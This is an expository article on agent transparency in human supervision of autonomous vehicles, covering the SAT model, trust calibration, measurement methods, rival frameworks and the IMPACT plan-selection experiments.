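# Agent transparency for people who supervise autonomous systems: the situation-awareness-based model and its evidence

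## What it takes to supervise autonomous machines

An agent is a software system or robot that pursues goals and chooses actions or plans with some independence, and the person responsible for supervising it is the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, defined agent transparency as how well the screen or other interface lets the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its practical question is what the operator needs to see to decide whether the agent should go ahead. The same report introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, under which the interface shows what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts.

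An operator in a harbour control room might supervise five unmanned vehicles: two aerial drones, two patrol boats and a ground robot on the quay. Radar detects a small, unidentified craft heading towards the fuel pier. A planning agent proposes sending the nearer boat to meet it, putting one drone overhead and leaving the other three vehicles on their rounds. The operator has perhaps a minute to accept, change or reject the plan.

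This harbour is invented, but the US military is paying for software that would create similar jobs. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost, opened a contest for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", with up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into commands that many kinds of vehicle can execute (DIU, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the software would have to turn one broad order into a detailed plan for several vehicles, then adapt the plan to new information without asking for further instructions. In November the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that the programme had advanced and repeated its aim of having one operator command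 a mixed fleet. An official quoted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) said the work would cut operators' workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators considered workload in live tests of the entries, but the department will not publish the results until the contest ends, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the software reduces it.

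### Supervisory control

The harbour operator's work is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, monitors them and intervenes when needed, without steering them continuously. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a recent example, an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat, along with satellite images, and sent four ground vehicles to look for it. The vehicles drove, took up positions and detected targets on their own, but they fired their simulated rocket only after a human approved.

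How much an agent does without asking varies between systems and can vary within a mission. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, describes agents that only report important information and ask for clarification. Others take over in circumstances that the designers set in advance, such as when the operator has too much to do, and hand back control once the subtask is complete. The most independent agents monitor the task and decide whether to step in. The human usually remains the final authority, especially in military settings, and the review lists the known problems with this role as operator error, poor situation awareness and trust that does not fit the agent. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, starts from the same difficulty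 in merchant shipping, where people ashore or on the bridge may come to supervise ships that avoid collisions on their own, and may struggle to intervene when they must.

Monitoring an autonomous vehicle is in some ways harder than steering it. A person who steers a patrol boat by hand learns about its condition from how it handles. If the boat responds sluggishly, for example, something has probably fouled the propeller. A supervisor does not get this feedback, and may go hours without needing to help the agent. Because nothing forces the supervisor to check on the boats during that time, their knowledge of what the boats are doing becomes outdated. When the agent does go wrong, they have to find out what is happening before they can respond. Human factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Making the agent more reliable does not simply remove the problem, because a supervisor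 who rarely has to intervene gets little practice at it.

Each vehicle goes unwatched for longer when an operator has more of them to supervise. Suppose that a proper look at one vehicle takes ten seconds. Each vehicle then goes unwatched for twenty seconds between looks if there are three, and for seventy if there are eight. The US Air Force is buying drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters, and *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposals that range from three drones per fighter to eight. F-22 pilots, who also have an aircraft to fly, are expected to be the first to control them from the air. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference in December 2026 that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it has connected everything. He wants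 an interface that makes the decision largely intuitive, much as a phone hides its own complexity. That goal is in some tension with transparency, because more explanation also gives the operator more to read.

Operators can also lose contact with a vehicle because of jamming or terrain. If the agent changes its plan while out of contact, the operator's screen will go on showing the old one. DIU's guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, is evidently meant to address this problem. It calls for realistic displays of communications and of the vehicles' autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control".

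### Situation awareness

An operator who is out of the loop loses situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley set out these three stages in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how much information an operator can take in and interpret, which is why the seventy unwatched seconds matter.

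In the harbour, perception means noticing the unidentified craft, its speed and heading, the position of the nearer patrol boat, and the boat's battery at 25 per cent. Comprehension means understanding from these facts that the craft is heading for the pier rather than passing it, and that the patrol boat doesn't have enough charge both to meet it and to get home. Projection means predicting that the patrol boat will reach the craft in six minutes, run out of power within half an hour and leave the north side of the harbour without a patrol. Then the operator acts, the situation changes, and the cycle starts again.

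Each stage depends on the one before, so an operator who overlooked the battery cannot foresee the gap on the north side. Failures at different stages still need different remedies. A brighter battery warning would help an operator who missed the reading, but not one who read 25 per cent and failed to connect it with the length of the trip.

An operator can also know the harbour well but understand the agent poorly. Suppose the agent picked the nearer boat based on distance alone, without considering its battery. An operator who sees only the proposal cannot tell whether the agent checked the charge and found it sufficient or never checked it, and the two cases call for opposite responses. Chen and colleagues made a similar distinction when they borrowed from Endsley. Their model concerns what a person needs to understand the agent's task, logic and predicted outcomes, rather than what a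 person must know about the whole situation, as Endsley's stages do.

### Trust, workload and the ways to get it wrong

No operator can rework every proposal from scratch, so supervision depends heavily on trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability in the case at hand, which can differ from its overall reliability. For example, an agent might be right in three cases out of four overall, but nearly always right about which drone to send and poor at anything that depends on battery charge. An operator who trusts it moderately on everything will trust it too little on the choice of drone and too much on proposals that depend on battery charge.

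So more trust is not in itself an improvement. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If an interface reveals that an agent is unreliable, the operator should trust the agent less, and a display that raised trust instead would do harm.

Miscalibrated trust leads to two opposite errors, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse is accepting the agent's wrong advice because of too much trust. The harbour operator misuses the agent by following its advice to send out the boat with the weak battery because the agent has been right all morning. Disuse is rejecting the agent's correct advice. After the boat loses power, the same operator may spend the afternoon turning down good plans. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people stop heeding the warnings.

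Operators can also trust an agent too much when it proposes nothing. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation raised no alert, for example when a second craft enters the far side of the harbour and the planning agent does not report it. They commit an error of commission when they follow the agent despite signs that it is wrong, such as the 25 per cent reading on the battery gauge.

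Many of these errors come from automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. According to the 2018 review, high reliability, inexperience and high workload encourage it. High reliability is a difficult condition for designers because operators have good reason to stop checking an agent that is usually right, so its rare wrong plans get the least scrutiny. Automation bias is also hard to detect from outcomes alone, because an operator who approves everything unread will appear to perform very well as long as the agent is right.

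Workload, the mental effort that a task demands, matters here because checking plans takes effort, and an operator with none to spare will either approve them unchecked or ignore them. Transparency could raise or lower workload. Chen and colleagues expected additional information to raise it, since the operator has more to read and process, but they also thought that the agent could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success. Only experiments can show whether the extra reading adds more work than the calculations save.

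### Four outcomes

Each piece of the agent's advice is either correct or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. Chen and colleagues label the four combinations with terms from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Here, the signal is correct advice.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's advice is correct** | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
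| **Agent's advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper disuse) |

Here, a "false alarm" is the operator's mistake of accepting bad advice, not an alarm that sounds for no reason.

Two rates summarise the table, and good supervision needs both to be high. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts (hits divided by the sum of hits and misses). The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects (correct rejections divided by the sum of correct rejections and false alarms).

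A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between an operator's hit rate and correct rejection rate. Suppose the harbour agent proposes 20 plans in a shift, of which 15 are correct and 5 are wrong. One operator accepts 14 of the correct plans and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, which gives a hit rate of 93 per cent and a correct rejection rate of 40 per cent. Another accepts 12 of the correct plans and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, which gives 80 per cent on both. Both operators make 16 right decisions out of 20, but the first accepts three wrong plans and the second only one. An operator who approved all 20 without looking would score 75 per cent for accuracy, with a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero. Researchers can also use these two rates to work out how well an operator tells correct advice from wrong, separately from how readily the operator agrees.

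Chen and colleagues also list a case that does not fit the grid, in which the agent is wrong and the operator rightly overrides it, but the operator's own plan is wrong too. They class this simply as an error. Spotting a bad plan and coming up with a better one are separate skills, and an interface might help with the first without helping much with the second.

### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

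Experimenters can count acceptances and rejections, but awareness, workload and trust are harder to measure. The experiments mostly use three kinds of instrument to measure them.

The usual way to measure situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation, such as how much charge the nearer boat has, why the agent chose it and where it will be in five minutes. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulation, so the score does not depend on how aware participants believe they are. It does depend on memory, so an operator who never memorises the battery reading because they know exactly where to find it will do worse on the question than in the job.

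Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants fill in after a task. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The researcher combines the six ratings into one score, sometimes weighting each by how much it mattered to the participant. Because the score is the participant's own summary of the whole session, it may barely reflect two frantic minutes in an otherwise quiet hour.

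Situation awareness can change without a change in workload, which is a reason to measure both. Van de Merwe tested transparent displays for collision avoidance with 34 navigators and found effects on their situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload.

Researchers also measure trust mostly with questionnaires. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about the system, for example that it is dependable or that its actions are hard to predict, and the researcher averages the answers. Reliance, in the broad sense, is what operators do with the agent's advice. Chen and colleagues divide this behaviour into "reliance", which is how far an operator depends on the agent as a source of information, and "compliance", which is whether the operator carries out what it suggests. An operator who consults only the agent but then does something other than what it suggests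 is high on reliance and low on compliance.

An operator's trust rating can differ from this behaviour. The harbour operator may think highly of the agent and still check every plan that involves the fuel pier, because a mistake there would be so serious. Another operator may think poorly of it but accept most of its plans because the craft arrives in six minutes and there is no time to draw up an alternative. The questionnaire also gives only one number for a session in which the operator made 20 separate decisions, so two people who both rate the agent at five out of seven may have accepted quite different plans.

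## The three levels of the transparency model

Level 1 of the SAT model covers basic information about the agent: its current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. This supports perception, the first of Endsley's stages, because it lets the operator see what the agent is doing. A map of the planned route can provide much of this information. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control station that draws a proposed path as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan.

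Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and supports comprehension. It includes the constraints that shaped the plan, such as fuel or a no-fly zone, and the affordances, which are features of the situation that help the agent, such as a clear line of sight. A map can easily show a no-fly zone, but other reasons are harder to draw. Chen and colleagues describe an idea from Kilgore and Voshell for operators who have several vehicles to choose from. The sooner a vehicle could reach the target, the larger its icon, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance that the agent passed over the closest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment.

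Level 3 covers the agent's predictions and supports projection. It includes the likely consequences of the plan, the plan's chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are. A timeline can show when each vehicle will finish its part of the job, and a wide band around a projected path can show that the vehicle may stray from it.

### Where the levels come from

The division into three levels comes from Endsley, whose stages describe the operator's awareness of a situation. Chen and colleagues described the agent by drawing on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, summarises the framework. A belief is information that the agent has about the world, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal that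 the agent has committed itself to achieving. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and from messages, selects a goal, then carries out a plan. These technical terms describe the state of a program and do not imply that it has a mental life.

Goals and intentions belong to Level 1 of the SAT model. Beliefs matter most at Level 2, because an agent's reasons for a plan depend on what it has recorded about the weather, the terrain or its own fuel.

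The remaining source is research on trust. Lee and See (2004) identified three things that affect how people come to trust automation. Purpose is what the designer built the system for, and whether people are using it that way. Process is whether its algorithms suit the task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Lee later proposed that an interface should show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator. Chen and colleagues put some of each at Level 1, namely the agent's current goal, its planning and progress, and its current performance, so purpose, process and performance do not correspond to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

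### A drone reroutes around a storm

Suppose one of the harbour operator's two drones is flying to a tanker anchored offshore, to film it for ten minutes and return. The direct flight takes 12 minutes, but a storm lies across the route, so the agent proposes a detour to the east that takes 18 minutes each way. The display could show the following.

| Level | On the display | What the operator can judge from it |
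|---|---|---|
| **1** | A dashed line to the tanker, passing east of the storm. The goal is still to film the tanker. | Whether the drone is still doing its job |
| **2** | Gusts on the direct route exceed the drone's limit. A no-fly zone blocks the western route. | Whether there is a good reason for the detour |
| **3** | Arrival in 18 minutes. Battery on landing: 24 per cent, with a required reserve of 20. | Whether the flight is still worth making |

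If the display showed only the drone's position, the operator would see it turn away from the tanker and might suspect a fault. Level 1 removes that worry but doesn't show whether the agent has a good reason to turn. Level 2 gives the reason and explains why the drone isn't taking the western route. Level 3 may still lead the operator to reject a sensible detour. For example, if the tanker is due to leave in 15 minutes, a drone that arrives in 18 is no use, and the operator should send something else.

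The battery forecast starts from a charge of 70 per cent and a loss of one percentage point a minute. Eighteen minutes out, ten over the tanker and eighteen back use 46 points, which leaves 24 per cent.

### How each level can mislead

Any of this information can be wrong or incomplete. Level 1 information is most likely to mislead when it is out of date, for example after the storm has cut the radio link. Chen and colleagues give a remedy, again from Kilgore and Voshell, in which the map marks where and when contact ended and where the vehicle was heading. A separate line shows the route the vehicle is instructed to take when the link fails.

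A Level 2 explanation can accurately report the agent's reasons even when those reasons are bad. For example, the port authority may have lifted the no-fly zone an hour ago and told the operator by telephone. The agent has no record of the call, so it rules out a western route that is now open and shorter. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the 2018 review, lists catching this kind of error as a main benefit of showing reasons. An operator who can see which constraints the agent used can tell it to ignore one that no longer matters. Without the explanation, the operator may never realise that there was a better plan.

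Level 3 depends on assumptions that the display may leave out. The 24 per cent figure assumes still air. If a headwind adds five minutes to the flight home, the drone lands with 19 per cent, below its reserve. Displaying a range instead of a single figure would warn the operator of this.

One bad input can also make several levels wrong at once. Chen and colleagues mention a weather report so old that it makes some plans obsolete. Suppose the agent's storm data are two hours old and the storm has since moved east. Level 1 is still accurate, because the drone does plan to go east. But the reason at Level 2 is now false, and so is the forecast at Level 3, which assumes a clear flight. The three levels are consistent because they all rest on the same old report, so an operator who treats that consistency as confirmation will send the drone into the storm.

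### Kinds of information, tested as a stack

The SAT levels need not build on one another as Endsley's stages do. Chen and colleagues call them different aspects of transparency and say that all three may not be necessary. They suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3).

The suggestion is plausible for the harbour, where an operator with ten seconds to spare can read "east, 18 minutes, 24 per cent" and decide. But in the case of the old weather report, those three items look just as good after the storm has moved, and the operator would need at least the report's age to notice the problem. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested whether Levels 1 and 3 are enough without Level 2.

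This gap exists because researchers typically start with a Level 1 display, then add Level 2, then Level 3. One squad-robot experiment in the 2018 review, for example, compared Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, all three, and all three with extra information about uncertainty. In such a study, doing better "at Level 3" means doing better with all three levels on the screen. Comparing that condition with the previous one isolates what predictions add for an operator who already has the reasons, but it cannot show what predictions would do without the reasons.

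Testing every combination of the three levels would take eight displays, including one with none of them, while a cumulative design needs three or four. Using fewer displays is understandable when each needs its own participants or session. But it also makes a drop in performance hard to explain when the third level is added, because the predictions may have been unhelpful or the screen may have been too full.

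### What the model predicts about trust

Chen and colleagues think that high transparency will probably lower trust in an unreliable agent, while producing moderate trust in a somewhat unreliable one and high trust in a perfectly reliable one. They expect trust in the unreliable agent to fall only if the operator understands from the display that it is unreliable, so evidence that the operator doesn't notice should not be expected to have an effect.

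The model predicts that transparency makes operators' trust follow an agent's reliability more closely, which an average trust score does not test. Suppose operators use two planning agents, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. On a bare display the two look alike, and operators rate their trust in each at 5 out of 7. A more transparent display moves the ratings to 6 and 3. Average trust falls from 5 to 4.5, but operators can now tell much better which agent to rely on. Researchers would find that transparency raises trust if they tested only the better agent, and that it lowers trust if they tested only the worse one.

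The 2018 review reports that transparency can increase trust in less reliable autonomy, because people trust an agent to recognise its limits when it reveals that it is very uncertain. This seems to conflict with the prediction. The conflict disappears if the operator trusts the agent's warnings more and its doubtful plans less. If the operator instead accepts more of the agent's plans, doubtful ones included, the display has made matters worse. Only a record of which plans people accepted can distinguish these two cases.

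Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes an experiment in which people used an imperfect automated tool to find targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust fell after the tool made errors, but recovered faster when they had been told why it failed. Lyons counts this as better-calibrated trust, but that is only right if the tool was reliable enough to justify the recovery. An explanation that led people to trust an unreliable tool again would produce the same result.

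### Lyons: the task, the team and the environment

Lyons wrote his paper a year before the SAT model appeared, and his account of transparency is broader. He lists six "models", by which he means things that the human and the robot should both understand. Four concern the robot and its surroundings:

- The intentional model is what the robot is for and the general rules it follows, including whether it might ever override a human's order.
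- The task model is what it is trying to do now, how far it has got, and how capable it is of doing it here.
- The analytical model is how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model is what it has registered about terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits.

The other two models concern the operator. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the operator's workload, fatigue and distress, so that the robot can offer to take on more work when the operator is overloaded.

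Much of this fits within the SAT levels. Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something has gone wrong if it shows that the robot is returning to base. This information about what the robot is doing belongs to Level 1. However, the original SAT model does not cover the division of labour or the operator's fatigue, and Chen's group did not add teamwork and two-way transparency until 2018.

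Lyons also differs in proposing that people learn these things from training as well as the interface. He thinks training is especially important for the intentional and analytical models. It would also reduce clutter on the screen. For example, a harbour operator who learned in training that the drone's battery forecast always assumes still air would not need a reminder on every flight. Lyons also distrusts experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot might change how much people rely on it.

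### SAFE-AI: starting from what the person needs

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) also uses three levels based on Endsley's stages. Its framework is for explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, and is meant for image classifiers as well as robots and planning agents. Sanneman and Shah describe the SAT model as centred on the agent, because it begins with the agent's attributes, and their own as centred on the human.

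A designer therefore begins with the operator's job. Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis, in which the designer lists the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision needs at all three levels. In the drone example, one decision is whether to allow the detour. To make it, the operator needs to know how old the storm data are and whether the battery reserve will hold, but probably doesn't need to know the drone's altitude. People with different jobs may need different displays of the same agent.

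The levels also differ from those in the SAT model. Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from Level 1 to Level 2, because a goal helps to explain an action. They put the agent's beliefs at Level 1 when the agent uses them as inputs to its decisions. A plan is Level 1 information when it is the output of a planning agent, but Level 3 when an agent is carrying it out, because the person can then see what the agent will do next. The dashed line on the harbour map would therefore move from Level 1 to Level 3 once the drone began to follow it.

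Sanneman and Shah's largest addition is to Level 3, which in SAFE-AI includes what the agent would do in other circumstances. The SAT display shows the operator that the drone will land with 24 per cent of its battery. A SAFE-AI display might also answer a question such as "What would make the direct route acceptable?" by showing that gusts would have to fall below the drone's limit. This could help an operator who expects the storm to weaken, but it takes more time to read. Sanneman and Shah warn that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people and hurt performance.

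### Endsley: the present, the future and the past

Endsley has since applied her theory to AI in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, which distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent, and of the teamwork between human and agent. The SAT model mostly covers awareness of the agent, so an operator could understand the rerouted drone completely and still forget about the craft heading for the fuel pier.

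In her talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley separates transparency from explanation. Transparency concerns the present and the future, and best supports situation awareness. Explanation mainly concerns the past and helps people build a mental model, a general understanding of how the system works. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the same distinction. Its committee thinks that in fast military operations people will base decisions mainly on the real-time display, and that explanations will mostly help them the next time.

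In the SAT model, Chen and colleagues place both brief reasons and full accounts of an agent's reasoning at Level 2. An operator can read "Gusts exceed the drone's limit" in a second and use it immediately, while a full account of how the agent scored 40 possible routes belongs in a review after the shift. Grouping them together gives a designer little help in deciding how much reasoning to put on the screen.

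Researchers also disagree about whether busy operators can use real-time transparency at all. The National Academies attribute to Miller the view that people in demanding military settings will have no attention left for evaluating an AI system, and so must learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The counterargument is that systems that learn will change after the operators' training ends, leaving operators with an outdated idea of how the systems behave. The answer probably depends on the pace of the work and on how often the agent changes.

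### Are the levels too loose?

These differences point to a more general objection, that the levels are too vague for designers to work out what to put on a screen. Some of the evidence is in the 2014 report itself, where Chen and colleagues list an agent's "history of past performance" under both Level 2 and Level 3. They put the weather report at Level 1, environmental constraints at Level 2, and the problem of an old weather report at Level 3. They also put their fuel display at Level 2, although it is plainly a forecast. It shows how much fuel a new plan would use and turns red if the total falls below the refuelling line.

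Experimenters have also used the labels differently. Bhaskara compared five studies, three of which used the SAT model to define their conditions. In two of these, the step after reasoning added predicted outcomes, such as a statement that one vehicle would probably arrive first. In the third, by Mercado and colleagues, it added uncertainty, such as a statement that nobody could be sure how fog would affect speed. Both are Level 3 information, but predicted outcomes would encourage an operator to accept the plan, while uncertainty would encourage the operator to check it again.

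Researchers who take the levels directly from Endsley also define them differently. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) defines Level 1 as an explanation of the current state of the world. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which adapts SAFE-AI to self-driving cars, defines it as the action that the car chose. In the harbour, a Level 1 display would show the storm under the first definition and the drone's turn under the second. The definitions of agent transparency and explainability also remain open, and are among the research questions in Verhagen (2026), a dissertation from Delft.

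Most of the overlap between levels in the 2014 report is defensible, because the level depends on which question a piece of information answers, and the same fact can answer more than one. A battery's charge belongs at Level 1 when the agent reports the current reading, Level 2 when it gives the charge as its reason for choosing a route, and Level 3 when it predicts the charge at landing. This reasoning explains less well why Chen and colleagues place uncertainty at Level 3, since the agent can also be unsure of its sensor readings or of what they mean. The National Academies, following Endsley and a co-author, recognise uncertainty at all three stages of awareness.

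The defence also does not help anyone compare experiments. In a study of "Level 3", the display may show a forecast, a warning about the forecast or both, as text or icons, and usually includes everything from Levels 1 and 2. The National Academies' committee also found that the content of transparency displays varied widely between studies, and said more work was needed to establish which information is most valuable in real time.

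The objection is therefore right that a level shouldn't be used to name an experimental treatment, as if "Level 2" meant the same thing in every study. The model is more useful as a checklist. A designer who asks what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen next is less likely to leave out something important, and can then use a task analysis like Sanneman and Shah's to settle the details. Chen and colleagues did not claim to have settled those details, and ended their report by asking researchers to compare actual designs and compile guidelines from the results.

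## Choosing between plans for several unmanned vehicles: the IMPACT experiments

Two of the earliest experiments to compare such designs came from a US military research project called IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies). "UxV" means an unmanned aerial, ground or surface vehicle. In both experiments, participants defended a military base with a mixed fleet while an agent proposed the plans. Mercado and colleagues reported the first in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues reported the second in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). The second experiment kept the task but changed the display.

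### Calling plays

Operators in IMPACT direct their vehicles by calling "plays", which are mission templates. The term comes from American football, where a short call starts a rehearsed move. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the example of reconnaissance of a route with specified numbers of aerial and ground vehicles. The operator picks a play, and the software works out which vehicles will go and how they will get there.

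Calling a play is much quicker than plotting a course for each vehicle, but the operator then approves details they did not work out themselves. IMPACT's researchers also wanted an agent that could recommend which play to call. The operator would then have to judge the agent's plan rather than make one.

The full system divides the planning among several agents. One selects the vehicles and sensors, another plans routes that get the vehicles to the objective on time, and a third monitors the mission for departures from the plan. The operator or the monitoring agent can interrupt a mission and restart planning. The interface runs on Fusion, an Air Force software framework that Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, describe as a basis for research on how people interact with flexible automation. IMPACT's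 developers designed the full interface for trained military personnel, who can revise the agent's planning constraints and ask for more of its rationale.

The transparency experiments used a much simpler laboratory simulation, with an adapted version of the interface and a scripted agent that researchers could quickly set to reveal more or less information. College students acted as operators. They could choose either of two plans, but they could not change a plan or question the agent about it.

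Scripting the agent makes it easier to attribute a difference in accuracy to the display, because the agent makes the same number of mistakes with each one. A working planner might happen to produce better plans with one display than with another. But the results come from students using the simulation, so they are not a test of the full system.

### One mission

The participant supervises six vehicles: two in the air, two on the ground and two on the water. Before a mission begins, they monitor the vehicles' positions and condition and receive four messages. According to Bhaskara, these might be patrol reports, updates on a vehicle or information from the commander, and only two of the four matter for the coming decision.

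The commander sends a mission, such as investigating an unknown craft near the shore. The agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a backup. The plans use different vehicles, routes and sensors, so the participant has to compare speed, coverage and capabilities in light of what the commander wants.

Suppose Plan A sends the fastest boat, while Plan B sends a slower one with a better camera. The agent ranks Plan A higher because it assumes speed matters most. However, one of the four messages said that the craft had stopped moving and the commander mainly wanted to know who was aboard. The agent does not have this information. A participant who remembers the message and realises that Plan A favours speed over image quality should choose Plan B.

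The details of that example are invented, but the agent made this kind of mistake in the experiments. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions, always because of outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so participants had the information they needed to catch each mistake. They also didn't have to devise a better plan, since Plan B was already on the screen.

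The agent's reasons can help here, as they would with the lifted no-fly zone. A participant who reads that the agent chose the boat for its speed can ask whether speed is what the commander needs, even though the reasons do not supply the missing fact.

### Reasons and uncertainty in the first experiment

Each participant in Mercado and colleagues' experiment did eight missions with each of three displays, so differences in skill between groups could not affect the comparison.

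The first display gave only the basic plan (Level 1). The second added the agent's reasons (Level 2), including the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and how the environment affected the choice. These appeared in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges varied in size and colour. The third added uncertainty (part of Level 3). A wedge and a vehicle icon became see-through to mark what was uncertain, and a line of text gave the reason, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed.

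| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| **Levels 1 and 2** | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| **Levels 1, 2 and 3** | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gain from adding reasons. The Level 1 figures come from subtracting that gain. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by how often Plan A was right (five missions out of eight) and wrong (three out of eight).

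Participants who saw only Level 1 information chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every Plan A without reading it. Having the right information in a message apparently did not help them much when they could not see why the agent preferred its plan.

Adding reasons raised the hit rate by 11 percentage points and the correct rejection rate by 12, so participants accepted more of the correct plans and fewer of the wrong ones. If the reasons had only made the agent more persuasive, participants would have accepted more of both. Australian researchers using a similar task have since found a less even pattern.

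Adding information about uncertainty raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points, but the hit rate rose by only two points, which was not statistically significant. Bhaskara interprets this as a sign that uncertainty encouraged participants to question the agent's recommendation. They did not reject more of the correct plans, as they would have if it had made them suspicious of everything.

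It is less clear why the warnings helped participants find the right plans to reject. The agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, so its warnings could not identify what it had missed. For example, a note about fog does not reveal what the commander wants. Perhaps any sign of doubt led participants to reread the messages, where they found the real problem. Or the warnings may have been more noticeable on the wrong plans, and participants could have used them as a cue without understanding the mistake. The acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

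Participants accepted 19 per cent of the wrong plans even with the fullest display, down from 45 per cent with Level 1. That would still be a serious failure rate if the plans involved a real base.

### Time, workload and trust

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload as the displays showed more information, whether workload was measured by participants' ratings or objectively. They contrasted this with previous research, in which transparency had improved performance but also increased response time and workload.

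The questionnaire measured trust in different parts of the agent's work separately. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. According to Bhaskara, the researchers expected this, because the information that supported the agent's transparency was always accurate, even when the agent's recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's suggestions and decisions was higher with the fullest display than with Level 1. The middle display did not differ significantly from either.

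The agent's recommendations were wrong three times out of eight with every display, so they were no more reliable when participants trusted them more. The evidence for better calibration is that participants became better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

Participants may have been rating the agent's usefulness rather than its reliability. If two agents are wrong equally often, the one that shows its reasons is more useful because its mistakes are easier to catch. Someone who rates that agent higher may have a sensible reason for doing so, even if the questionnaire is about the agent's decisions.

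### Separating projection from uncertainty

The first experiment did not show which part of Level 3 caused the extra correct rejections. The 2018 review says the third display added projections, including uncertainty, while Bhaskara says it added uncertainty about the agent's recommendation. Under either description, participants never saw projections without uncertainty information.

Stowers and colleagues' experiment separated projections from uncertainty. Its simplest display included reasons, so it was equivalent to the middle display in the first experiment. The second display added projections, and the third added uncertainty as well.

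| Step | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Simplest display** | Basic plan | Basic plan and reasons |
| **Next display** | Adds reasons | Adds projections |
| **Fullest display** | Adds Level 3 information, with uncertainty | Adds uncertainty |

The researchers also moved most of the transparency information to a separate area below the map, where it appeared as text and on a sliding scale. The scale showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The text gave reasons for both plans, for example that one drone was the fastest and that a ground vehicle could avoid pedestrians.

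The participant then saw the agent's projection of which vehicle would arrive first. The uncertainty statement gave the information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, the agent had no information about how long a search for a man would take, and assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly.

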